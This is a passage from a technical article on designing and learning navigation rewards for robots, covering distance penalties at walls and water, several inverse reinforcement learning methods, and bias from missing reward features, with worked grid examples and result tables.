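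The cancellation also fails if the reward gives a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for retreating. A robot can then step back and collect the same bonus again. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained 20 agents with such a bonus on small grids, and none learned the task. In tests after training, they moved in loops in almost every episode. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) guards against this by giving the bonus at most once per location, and only while the distance to the goal is falling. The paper notes that a longer path can still sometimes earn slightly more than a shorter one.

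A distance penalty charges d(s′) at every step, which favours arriving early. The closeness feature in the robot's reward works in much the same way, since it pays more at every step the robot spends nearer the dock. (That holds if the robot keeps collecting after it arrives. If the trip ended on arrival, it could earn more by hovering one tile away.)

With discounting, progress rewards and distance penalties rank routes identically. Call the discounted penalty C = d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + … The discounted progress is

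(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + … = d₀ + γC − C = d₀ − (1 − γ)C.

The starting distance d₀ is the same for every route, so whichever route has the lowest discounted penalty also earns the most progress. At γ = 0.99 the differences between routes are a hundredth of the size, and at γ = 1 they are gone. (Potential-based shaping multiplies d(s′) by γ, which makes the sum cancel even with discounting.)

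### A wall between the robot and the goal

Put the robot at (0,0) and the goal at (2,0). Wall cells fill x = 1 from y = −2 to y = 2. The robot can step in four directions or stay where it is, and each step costs the Euclidean distance from the tile it lands on to the goal. Once it reaches the goal it pays nothing more. The shortest way round takes eight steps:

| Tile reached | (0,1) | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,3) | (2,3) | (2,2) | (2,1) | (2,0) |
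|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2.24 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 3.16 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The total penalty for going round the wall is 17.8. Waiting at (0,0) adds a penalty of 2 per step, or 16 over eight steps and 18 over nine. A planner that looks eight or fewer steps ahead will therefore leave the robot beside the wall, while one that looks nine steps ahead will send it round, because the penalty for doing so is 0.2 lower than for waiting.

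With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor, waiting costs 2/(1 − γ) and the detour costs

2.24 + 2.83γ + 3.61γ² + 3.16γ³ + 3γ⁴ + 2γ⁵ + γ⁶.

At γ = 0.8, this comes to 10 for waiting and 10.6 for the detour, so the robot waits. At γ = 0.9, it comes to 20 for waiting and 13.7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The two options are equal at about γ = 0.82, and the progress reward has the same threshold because of the identity above.

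These thresholds depend on the size of the wall and the robot's possible moves. If the wall reaches five cells on either side of the robot's row, the detour takes 14 steps and incurs a total penalty of 51.9. Waiting then scores better for horizons up to 25 steps, or for discount factors below about 0.95. A designer who set γ to 0.9 would see the robot go round the smaller wall in testing, but it would then wait in front of the larger one. If the robot can also step diagonally, including past the corners of the wall, the detour round the smaller wall takes six steps and incurs a penalty of 11.2, so waiting scores better only for horizons up to five steps.

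A bonus for reaching the goal helps only if the planning horizon is long enough to include the arrival. With a horizon of eight steps, any bonus above 1.8 gets the robot round the small wall. With seven steps, no bonus is large enough, because every plan ends before the robot arrives. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), which uses grids with holes, makes the distance reward tiny compared with the goal reward. Reaching the goal earns 3, while a cell two steps away by Manhattan distance, ignoring holes, earns about 0.004. Without discounting, a robot would have to wait on that cell for 810 steps to earn as much as it gets for arriving.

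If the penalty used path distance, it would be 8 for each step spent waiting and 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 for the steps of the detour. Because the penalty falls with every step of the detour, the robot goes round at any horizon and any discount factor. Even the equal mix of the two distances works here, since the penalty is 5 per step for waiting, while for the detour it starts at 4.6 and falls.

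If the wall is replaced with water that the robot can cross, the robot drives straight through, because the penalty is 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, against 17.8 for the detour. Crossing is best at every horizon and every discount factor, so a longer horizon no longer helps. Path distance, as defined so far, doesn't help either, because the robot can travel over a flooded tile and the shortest route across it is two steps long. Someone has to either count wet tiles as blocked or add an extra penalty for entering them. Without discounting, the detour is better only if that extra penalty exceeds 16.8. With an extra penalty of 20, the robot would take the detour if the planner looks at least nine steps ahead, but would wait at the water's edge if it looks only eight steps ahead.

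If the wall is missing from the map, the planner predicts that the robot will reach the goal in two steps at a cost of 1. Instead, the robot drives into the wall, stays where it was, makes the same plan and hits the wall again.

The robot had the same distance penalty as its reward in the cases where it waited, went round, drove through the water and kept hitting the wall. Its behaviour also depended on the dynamics model and the planning horizon, so the learned weights alone aren't enough to predict what it will do at an obstacle. Predicting that requires running the planner on the new map with the horizon and discount factor the robot will use.

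### Agents stuck at real and simulated obstacles

The planner in the grid example finds the best plan under its reward. An agent that learns by trial and error can get stuck even when reaching the goal would earn the most, because it first has to find the way round by chance. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) uses a maze designed to cause this problem. At every step the agent receives a penalty equal to its Euclidean distance from the exit, and reaching the exit earns 10,000 points. Reaching it is clearly the best outcome, but an obstacle blocks the direct line, so the agent first has to move away from the exit and take larger penalties at each step.

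Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) show the effect in *Keeping Your Distance*. They trained agents in two mazes with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored each attempt by the agent's final straight-line distance from the goal. No agent reached the goal in five runs per maze, and in one maze the agents kept settling in a corridor along the top. The researchers then ran attempts in pairs from the same start and treated the place where one attempt ended as somewhere the other should avoid. With that change, all runs found the goal, even though the reward still used straight-line distance. Better exploration can therefore make up for a misleading distance when the goal is the best place to end up. It would not help a robot whose reward makes driving through water the best plan.

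Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, used a reward that rises at every step as the straight-line distance shrinks. They report that it creates local maxima, positions from which every small move looks worse, and that success depended heavily on the layout of the maze. A reward based on the number of maze cells left to travel did better overall. But when only every third or fourth cell gave a reward, the standard algorithms tended to converge on a poor policy even with distance measured in cells.

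The largest gap comes from drones. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on progress in Euclidean distance and another on progress in path distance, which they computed from the training map. In flight, both policies had only the drone's own sensors. They then flew the drones in simulation through eight cluttered scenes that neither policy had seen. The success rates were:

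| Target speed | Euclidean distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 52% | 62% |
| 5 m/s | 35% | 68% |
| 7 m/s | 21% | 56% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 44% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to traps such as U-shaped obstacles, which fits the wall example. But success rates don't distinguish drones that got stuck from drones that crashed, and the Euclidean policy got so much worse with speed that it suggests crashes played a part.

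Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran a more controlled comparison. They changed only the reward, fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, and used the exact shaping formula, under which both distances leave the best policy unchanged. The agent had to find the one gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. It could see only a small area around itself, not the whole map. With the larger of two fields of view, the final success rate averaged 93% with path distance, 76% with no distance term and 61% with Euclidean distance. The Euclidean agents did not differ reliably from those with no distance term. The advantage of path distance over no term was borderline (p = 0.0499), but it was clearer with the smaller view.

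Early in training, 53% of the Euclidean agents' attempts ended in lava, against 29% with path distance and 23% with no distance term. This was partly because the straight line leads across the lava. It was also because the distance term has to drop to zero when an attempt ends to keep the shaping formula valid, so an agent that dies is rewarded as if it had covered the remaining distance. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned the Euclidean agents about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The path-distance agents faced the same rule and still died less often. Their path distance was the shortest route around both walls and lava, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar had already decided how to treat hazards, as the water example requires.

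Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results don't show that path distance is always the better choice. When agents had the smaller view on an easier grid, with a wall instead of lava, three of the ten using path distance never learned, while every agent without a distance term did. The researchers tested one explanation, which failed, and left the cause open.

Savva and colleagues tested how well straight-line behaviour works in ordinary buildings, using a simple program that turns to face the goal and drives forward. It succeeded on 23% of trips in one set of buildings and 12% in another. They counted a trip as a success only if the program stopped within 0.2 m of the target by path distance, so stopping on the wrong side of a thin wall was a failure.

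Sometimes the obstacle is crossable. Klein and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to reach goals in a U-shaped maze, using a learned estimate of distance in place of a hand-written reward. One version ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal region and fell over. Other researchers had presented a similar vault as a new capability, but Klein and colleagues consider it undesirable because the humanoid gets to the goal without learning to walk well enough to stay there. Whoever designed the maze presumably meant the wall to be impassable, but the simulator's dynamics allowed the humanoid to cross it.

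### Rewards for staying near the demonstration

Another way to use a few demonstrations is to skip the goal and reward the robot for being close to something the person did. Dong, Omori and Ross, in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, study the simplest version, which charges each state its distance to the nearest demonstrated state:

r(s) = −min d(s, sᵉ), taken over all demonstrated states sᵉ.

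In the grid, the person demonstrates a straight drive from (0,0) to (2,0) before anyone puts up the wall. With Euclidean distance, this reward gives the three tiles on that line no penalty and the eight-step detour a total penalty of 15. Waiting at (0,0) also has no penalty, because the start is a demonstrated state. No horizon or discount factor will get the robot to leave, so this reward does worse at the wall than a penalty on distance to the goal. Even if the person had demonstrated the detour, waiting at the start would be just as good as following it.

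Dong and colleagues found something similar when robots had to explore for themselves. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks with two demonstrations each, agents trained on this reward never succeeded. They explain that the reward gives high credit to states that resemble the wrong phase of the task, such as the beginning. When each moment of the robot's attempt was compared only with the same stage of the demonstration, the agents averaged 46% success. In the grid, this change would penalize a robot for waiting at the start while the demonstrated detour moved further ahead.

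The same nearest-state reward did well when agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. Across six collections from mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained on the reward from a single demonstration scored a total of 404, against 390 for agents trained on the true reward. The demonstration came from the same maze as the other recordings, so it already followed the corridors, and the recordings contained only moves that the walls allowed. These two conditions probably explain much of the result, and neither holds in a room with a new wall.

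Two other methods treat closeness differently. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) gives a bonus for being near a demonstrated observation, but makes it larger the closer that point in the demonstration was to success, so the robot has a reason to move on from the start. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) rewards the robot when it could reach a demonstrated state with its next action. A robot on a tile just across a wall from the person's route then gets no reward, however small the gap. A robot several steps away from the route gets none either, so an extended version also counts demonstrated states within reach of a longer series of actions.

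## What learned rewards do where no demonstration went

A designer who rewards closeness to demonstrated states sets the value of all other states in advance. When a program learns the reward instead, the values it gives to undemonstrated states depend on the training method. Those values matter most when someone uses the reward in a different setting. To test such reuse, researchers learn a reward in one setting, freeze it, and use it to train a new agent from scratch in another, without showing the agent any demonstrations.

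### A wall that moves after learning

An early test of this kind, from 2017, moved a wall. In a small simulated maze, a point had to reach a goal, and during learning it had to go round the wall on the left. In the test it had to go round on the right. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared two versions of adversarial IRL. In one, the reward could depend on both the state and the action. The other split the learned function into two parts:

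g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Only g is the reward, and it depends on the state alone. The other two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. During training, h can absorb whatever depends on where the agent can move next in the maze, and the experimenters discard h afterwards.

They ran a second test on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards, after shrinking and disabling two of its legs. They also tried moving a policy directly, using GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which learns to imitate the demonstrator without producing a reusable reward. The average scores over five runs were:

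| What the experimenters transferred | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Learned reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward did no better than the copied policy, because it rewarded the agent for taking the old route, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl on its two remaining legs, but scored only about 41% as much as an ant trained with the true reward. With the other methods, it didn't move forward.

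A small example, adapted from the paper's appendix, shows why a reward for actions is fragile. Suppose a robot at a junction can take the left corridor to room A or the right corridor to room B. It gets a reward of 1 for returning from room A and −1 for returning from room B. A reward of 1 for choosing left and −1 for choosing right produces the same behaviour. If someone swaps the two rooms, the robot goes right under the original reward. Under the action reward it still goes left, and each trip now scores −1 on the original reward.

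A theorem guarantees that, in the state-only version, a fully trained g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, every action has one certain outcome, and a condition called decomposability holds. Call two states linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Decomposability holds when chains of these links connect all the states. The robot's room satisfies this condition. To see why, imagine the floor tiles coloured like a chessboard. An ordinary step always changes colour, so ordinary steps link black tiles only to black ones and white tiles only to white ones. But a step into the outside wall leaves the robot on the same tile, while an ordinary step from that tile leads to the opposite colour, so the two colours are linked.

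A reward restricted to states can't penalize driving up a ramp more than driving down it. On the simulated "half-cheetah", where learning and testing used the same environment, the state-only version scored only 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one.

A few demonstrations also can't provide enough data to train g fully. The proof assumes that g matches the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state, including those the demonstrator never visited. The maze experiment may have partly avoided this problem by using a very simple reward, with g a linear function of the state. If the state is the point's coordinates, a linear reward is a tilted plane, so it can favour one side of the maze over the other but can't mark a patch of floor in the middle as dangerous.

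The learned reward didn't need to account for the maze's wall, because the wall was solid and the new agent discovered it by bumping into it during training. If the experimenters had put water there instead, a reward shaped like a tilted plane would have given the agent no reason to go around it.

A reward learned through adversarial IRL may also fail to penalise mistakes that a new agent is likely to make when it starts from scratch. The classifier learns from the policy's recent behaviour, so once the policy has stopped making an early mistake, later updates can undo the penalty for it. In the 2017 experiments, keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds of training as negative examples reduced this problem.

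### Four demonstrations in an open plane

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards on agents that started in new positions. Each agent was a point that had to reach the centre of an empty plane. The researchers gave the learning program four demonstrations of five steps each, one from each corner, and then trained new agents from starting positions that didn't overlap with the demonstrated ones.

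Adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and about equally low everywhere else, so an agent that started between the arms of the X had almost nothing to guide it. Szot and colleagues attribute this to the maximum-entropy objective, which separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the current policy's but doesn't measure whether the reward would help an agent elsewhere.

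Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. BC stands for behavioural cloning, which means fitting a policy directly to the demonstrator's actions. The program repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment, score the visited states with the current reward, and update the policy once to collect more of that reward.
2. At each demonstrated state, compare the updated policy's action with the demonstrator's, and average the squared differences.
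3. Work out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and through it the squared differences. Change the reward in the direction that shrinks them.

In symbols, if ψ stands for the reward's parameters and θ′(ψ) for the policy's parameters after the update, the program minimises

average of (π_θ′(ψ)(s) − a)² over the demonstrated states s and actions a.

The policy explores while it learns, so the update depends on the reward in places the demonstrator never visited. The resulting reward was highest at the centre and fell off in every direction, like an upside-down bowl. All the methods used the same type of small neural network for the reward, so the network alone doesn't explain the difference between this shape and the X.

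Szot and colleagues then measured how far from the goal the new agents ended up, though the formula they give is for squared distance. They also repeated the experiment with an obstacle. The plus-or-minus figures are standard errors over three training runs.

| Method | Open plane, demonstrated starts | Open plane, new starts | Obstacle, demonstrated starts | Obstacle, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
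| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.60 | 0.79 ± 0.65 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 | 1.42 ± 0.17 | 1.42 ± 0.18 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 | 1.07 ± 0.39 | 0.83 ± 0.01 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 | 0.61 ± 0.33 | 1.53 ± 0.24 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 | 2.02 ± 0.18 | 2.01 ± 0.18 |

The clearest sign of overfitting comes from f-IRL, a method built on maximum entropy, which went from 0.08 at the demonstrated starts to 1.04 at the new ones, with a small error. The usual comparison is between 0.04 for BC-IRL and 0.53 for adversarial IRL, but the error on the adversarial IRL figure is larger than the figure. The same is true of exact maximum entropy, and three runs are too few to say much about either method.

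The X also peaked close to the goal, only 0.04 from the centre, because all four demonstrations ended there. When Szot and colleagues trained the adversarial IRL agents for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the agents ended up 0.08 away. So for this task the overfitted reward mostly slowed learning. An agent with enough training time, or a planner that looks far enough ahead, could still find the goal.

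A harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm learned from 100 demonstrations of reaching for points inside a cube with 20 cm sides. In the hardest version, the cube had 55 cm sides, so only about 5% of the targets lay where the demonstrations had been. New agents trained on the BC-IRL reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for adversarial IRL and 35% for copying the demonstrator's actions directly.

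The number of demonstrations had little effect on this result. With 5 demonstrations instead of 100, BC-IRL fell from 76% to 69%, well within the error, and adversarial IRL rose from 38% to 42% (its score with 100 demonstrations differs slightly between the two comparisons). The extra 95 demonstrations all came from the same small cube, so they added little information about targets outside it.

### The bowl at an obstacle

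A bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal depends only on the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to it. That is correct in an open plane, where nothing stands between the agent and the goal. But four demonstrations in an open plane would have produced the same reward even if the task were later to take place in a building, where walls can block the direct route.

The learned reward's bowl shape makes the trap at a wall slightly worse. Szot and colleagues describe the bowl as roughly quadratic, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance to the goal. In the earlier grid example, with a small wall between the robot and the goal, the penalty is 4 for each step of waiting and 50 in total for the eight-step detour. A planner that looks 12 or fewer steps ahead will therefore leave the robot waiting, whereas the limit is 8 steps when the penalty is plain distance. With an unlimited horizon,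 the robot goes round only if the discount factor is above about 0.90, compared with about 0.82 for plain distance.

In one version of their experiment, Szot and colleagues placed an off-centre obstacle in the agent's way, started the agent only in the top right-hand corner, and provided 100 demonstrations of going round the obstacle. The policy that BC-IRL trained alongside the reward ended 0.08 from the goal. But when they trained a new agent on the finished reward, it ended 0.62 from the goal with the same starting positions and 0.79 with new ones. They conclude that BC-IRL still generalises better than the alternatives, but the table doesn't really support that for exact maximum entropy, which scored 0.83 with the new positions. The difference of 0.04 is far smaller than the error.

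They also compared the learned reward with two hand-written ones in the obstacle task. A reward only for reaching the goal didn't work. A reward for progress in Euclidean distance did better than the BC-IRL reward, even though it ignored the obstacle and the BC-IRL reward was learned from 100 demonstrations of avoiding it. The obstacle was probably easy to get round, and the discount factor was 0.99, high enough to make the detour worthwhile in both of the earlier wall examples. This result from one obstacle is evidence that a Euclidean reward can be good enough when the obstacle is solid and doesn't form much of a trap.

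Suppose the person has demonstrated four crossings from the west door, and the robot now starts from a new door in the north wall, with a puddle on the straight line to the dock. A bowl-shaped reward increases with every step through the puddle. An X-shaped reward gives the puddle and the dry floor around it the same low value, so the robot will drive through the puddle if that is the quickest way to the demonstrated strip. Once there, it has a reason to stay on the strip, so it will avoid any water further along that the person never crossed. The overfitted X-shaped reward therefore offers some accidental protection, but it guides the robot poorly from new starting points. Both rewards fit the four crossings, so choosing between them is the kind of arbitrary choice that Lazzati and Metelli warn about.

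Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Generalize and Guide* that a reward learned from a few demonstrations has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour and also guide the agent when it strays from that behaviour. To achieve both, they add plentiful demonstrations of related tasks and the agent's own experience. On navigation and manipulation tasks with varying object positions, table layouts and starting poses, their agents succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the strongest competing method on each task. Related tasks can supply detours that the few target demonstrations lack, but they help with an obstacle such as water only if somebody in the related data had to avoid it.

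### Smoothing a reward map at a doorway

Some navigation researchers add the smoothness directly. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated robot to pass a person coming the other way through a narrow doorway. They had 15 demonstration data points from seven combinations of start and goal positions. A neural network took a top-down image, the robot's goal, and the recent paths of the robot and the person, then produced a reward for each cell of a 60 by 60 grid covering 6 by 6 m.

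Fifteen data points left many cells unvisited, so Kathuria and colleagues generated more. For each demonstration they picked six random starting points near the robot's own and used the map to extend the path to them. This spread the reward over more of the floor, but the random starts also left isolated cells with much higher or lower rewards than their neighbours, where the robot could get stuck. To remove these, they added a smoothing penalty. For two nearby cells whose rewards differ by x, it is proportional to

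x² × exp(−x² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how large a difference counts as large. With σ at 1, a difference of 0.5 costs 0.22 and a difference of 1.4 costs 0.74, but a difference of 4 costs only 0.005. The penalty therefore flattens small differences and leaves large ones nearly alone.

This works for a wall that shaped many of the demonstrated paths, because the reward will already have a sharp edge there, but not for an untested constraint. In the earlier example, the weight on water settled at about −5 when the water was in the way and −0.0045 when it was in a far corner. With σ at 1, smoothing would leave the first edge almost unchanged and push the second even closer to zero.

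Kathuria and colleagues ran 13 new episodes five times each. The robot succeeded in about 92% of runs with the smoothed reward and about 82% with the unsmoothed one, a difference of six or seven runs out of 65. A standard collision-avoidance controller following the shortest path succeeded only in the three episodes where the robot and the person didn't block each other. With an added rule that made the robot back up to its starting position in a deadlock, the controller did about as well as the unsmoothed reward but took around 30 seconds longer.

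These results are good for so few demonstrations, and yielding to a person is hard to write down as a reward. They are weaker evidence about obstacles. All 13 episodes took place in the same scene as the demonstrations, with different start and goal positions. The extra paths came from a map that already contained the walls, and the same collision-avoidance controller turned the planned path into movements, so the learned reward didn't have to prevent collisions by itself.

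### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network with a short program that a language model writes. Apple researchers first released the method in 2025. It uses both expert and negative trajectories. The negative ones initially come from an agent that acts at random.

The language model reads some of these trajectories and writes a set of candidate reward functions in Python. An evolutionary search then scores each candidate by how well it separates expert states from negative ones, using the same kind of classifier as adversarial IRL. The search picks candidates, favouring those with high scores, and gives the language model their code and examples of states they scored badly. The model rewrites the code, and the search keeps the best programs. This repeats for up to 100 generations in the reported settings.

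The full method has one more stage, which trains an agent on the best reward and adds that agent's trajectories to the negative examples, so the next round of search can correct rewards the agent has exploited. Sapora and colleagues used this stage only for simulated robot bodies such as the ant, where they repeated it ten times. They ran one search using the original trajectories for their grid-world and phone-app tasks.

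The grid world, BabyAI, consists of small rooms with coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors, and an instruction such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per task, the search found rewards that ranked every expert state in the held-out data above every negative one. The success rates of agents trained on these rewards, for a selection of tasks, were:

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 trajectories | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories |
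|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Sort two balls by colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Training on GRACE's reward can work better than training on the true reward because the true reward is given only on success, whereas the generated code often rewards getting closer to the goal. GRACE outperforms GAIL partly because its programs read a grid that lists the type and colour of every object, while the GAIL baseline worked from images.

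Some rewards were correct but gave agents too little guidance. On the task with two doors, agents trained on an early reward got stuck partway. Sapora and colleagues then showed the language model whole expert trajectories with the reward at each state and asked it to make the reward rise steadily along them. Agents trained on the revised reward learned the task quickly.

Other programs specified the task incorrectly. In the two-door task, GRACE often proposed a reward that didn't check whether the agent opened the doors in the required order. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where they landed. Sapora and colleagues say a relevant negative trajectory, such as one with the doors opened in the wrong order, easily fixes these errors. This works for mistakes that someone has anticipated or an agent has already made.

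The published code for one BabyAI reward returns 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the Manhattan distance to the nearest target. An earlier version gave 100 whenever the agent was next to the target, whichever way it faced. Anyone who reads Python can spot and correct that error. They can also see that the program has a number for "wall" in its list of objects but never uses it to calculate the reward.

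This omission does little harm when the obstacle is a solid wall. In the earlier example with the small wall, the robot starts two cells from the target by Manhattan distance, so waiting there earns a third of a point per step. That adds up to about 33 points over a 100-step episode, well below the 100 for reaching the target. Going around the wall is therefore still the best plan, although an agent learning by trial and error might take a while to find it. If the obstacle were water, however, the program would deduct nothing for crossing it.

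The training data gave the search little information about the route. BabyAI episodes end when the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. A reward could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing an expert who walked around a hazard from one who walked through it.

Readable code can also expose a reward that has only picked up a statistical pattern. In the program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of two numbered features, on the grounds that expert states typically have negative values there. But the code adds those negative values to the reward, which lowers it. A reader can spot both the statistical rule and the mistake, while either could go unnoticed in a neural network. However, Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE struggled with the many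 numbers that describe a humanoid body and that programs are a poor fit for raw images.

However, an engineer can't tell from the code why a term is missing. A reward with no term for water looks the same whether the demonstrator was happy to drive through water or never came across any. If the program does penalize water, the penalty may come from the demonstrations or from the language model's general knowledge about robots. That knowledge could be useful because it doesn't depend on the demonstrations. To find out where the penalty came from, the engineer would have to run the search again with different demonstrations and see whether the penalty is still there.

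Using the agent's trajectories as negative examples doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the training room contains a puddle that the person never had to avoid, and the agent drives through it. The search will then treat both the wet tiles and the dry tiles on the agent's route as negative. If the training room has no water, the agent's trajectories there will never cross any, however long it practices.

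## Features that can express obstacles and route length

Demonstrations in a room without water give a program no reason to penalise water. A different error can occur when the person clearly steers away from an obstacle but none of the reward's features describes that obstacle. More demonstrations of the same kind don't fix this error.

### The best fit without a clearance feature

Suppose the person dislikes driving the robot right beside a shelf, because it might knock something off. Clearance means the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the simplest clearance feature is 1 on a tile next to the shelf and 0 elsewhere. The person's true reward is −1 for each of those tiles, and the person doesn't care about the rug. The designer forgot about clearance and gave the program only the rug feature. Three equally long routes lead to the dock:

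| Route | Tiles beside the shelf | Rug tiles | How often the person takes it | Best fit with the rug feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 10.7% | 44.7% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 78.7% | 44.7% |

Maximum-entropy IRL has to match the person's average number of rug tiles, which is 0.21 per trip. Only route A crosses the rug, so the fitted model, with a rug weight of −0.72, predicts the correct frequency for that route. Routes B and C have the same feature counts, so the model gives them the same probability.

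Even with a million trips, the estimate would only get closer to −0.72, and the average log-probability of a trip would still be 0.29 lower than under the true reward.

The mistake matters more in another room, where one route crosses two rug tiles in the open and an equally long one goes past two tiles beside a shelf. The person would choose the rug route 88% of the time, but the fitted reward predicts 19%. A planner that maximises the fitted reward will always send the robot past the shelf.

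How much of the missing term ends up in the listed features depends on how strongly they go together. Let f be the listed features with true weights w*, and g the missing feature with true weight c. When the weights are small, the fitted model's average feature counts are roughly

average of f over all routes + Cov(f) w,

where Cov stands for covariances taken with all routes equally likely. The person's average counts are roughly

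average of f over all routes + Cov(f) w* + Cov(f, g) c.

The best fit makes the two equal, so

w ≈ w* + Cov(f)⁻¹ Cov(f, g) c.

Statisticians call the last term omitted-variable bias. In the shelf example, the covariance of rug and shelf tiles is 4/9 and the variance of rug tiles is 8/9, so half of the shelf penalty moves to the rug, giving −0.5. The exact answer is −0.72, which differs because the approximation assumes small weights and the shelf's weight of −1 isn't small.

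If a fourth route crosses two rug tiles well away from the shelf, rug and shelf tiles are no longer correlated, and the best rug weight is exactly 0. The reward then doesn't reflect the person's dislike of the shelf at all. The model predicts that the person passes the shelf on half of all trips, but they do so on only 12%.

### Checking whether the features can explain the demonstrations

A robot can sometimes detect that its features are inadequate. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this with β, the number that describes how consistently the demonstrator follows the reward. Most methods fix β in advance. Here the program infers it together with the weights, using

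P(trajectory | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(trajectory)),

where Φ holds the trajectory's feature totals and θ holds the weights, written as costs. The program considers only weight vectors of length 1, because otherwise doubling θ and halving β would give the same probabilities. If some θ explains the demonstration well, the program assigns it a high β. If none does, the best available explanation is that the person was acting almost at random, and β is low for every θ.

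In one example, a robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a table, with features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup near the table led to the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less tidy demonstration of the same preference led to the same weights with a lower β. A third demonstration was perfect but kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The program then assigned almost equal probability to all the weight vectors and favored the lowest values of β. The robot could then stop and ask for help, or ignore the demonstration.

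With only one feature, as in the shelf example, β is the size of the rug weight. It is 0 in the room with four routes, which would be a clear warning. In the room with three routes it is 0.72, compared with 1 if the program had the right feature, so the driver would seem to dislike rugs and be slightly careless. The check works best when nothing else in the reward can stand in for the missing feature, because a stand-in makes the result more misleading.

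Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for noise, and that a richer set of features makes this mistake more likely because some combination will usually fit. They expect that only a lot of varied human input would expose the problem. An untested constraint doesn't lower β, since the existing features explain four uneventful crossings well.

### Listing features and building them from parts

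The simplest remedy is for the designer to write the missing feature by hand. Its form matters as well as its subject. For the laptop, Bobu and colleagues add up

max(0, L − distance to the laptop)

over the trajectory, where L is the radius of a zone around it. With L at 0.3 m, a position 0.1 m away adds 0.2 and anything beyond 0.3 m adds nothing. A feature equal to plain distance would not do the same job. With a positive weight, it would keep rewarding the arm for moving from three metres away to four.

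The designer also has to think of every feature beforehand, and sometimes of combinations of features. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is often difficult to choose features whose weighted sum gives the true reward. For example, driving fast may be fine, and so may driving near a puddle, but separate weights on speed and nearness can't express that doing both at once is bad.

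In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) describe a program that builds combinations of features. The designer supplies a large collection of simple component features, and the program joins relevant ones with "and". It alternates between finding a reward over all states that fits the demonstrations and describing that reward with combinations of components, so the demonstrations guide which features it builds.

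The researchers tested the method, FIRL, on a simulated highway. One "lawful" demonstrator avoided speeding in the right lane, and a reward must combine speed and lane to express that preference. The comparison included maximum margin planning (MMP), which learns weights for the given features, and MMPBoost, which adds new features by training classifiers. The version of MMPBoost shown here started with one speed feature that the researchers already knew was relevant.

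| Method | Mispredicted actions | Distance from demonstrator's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
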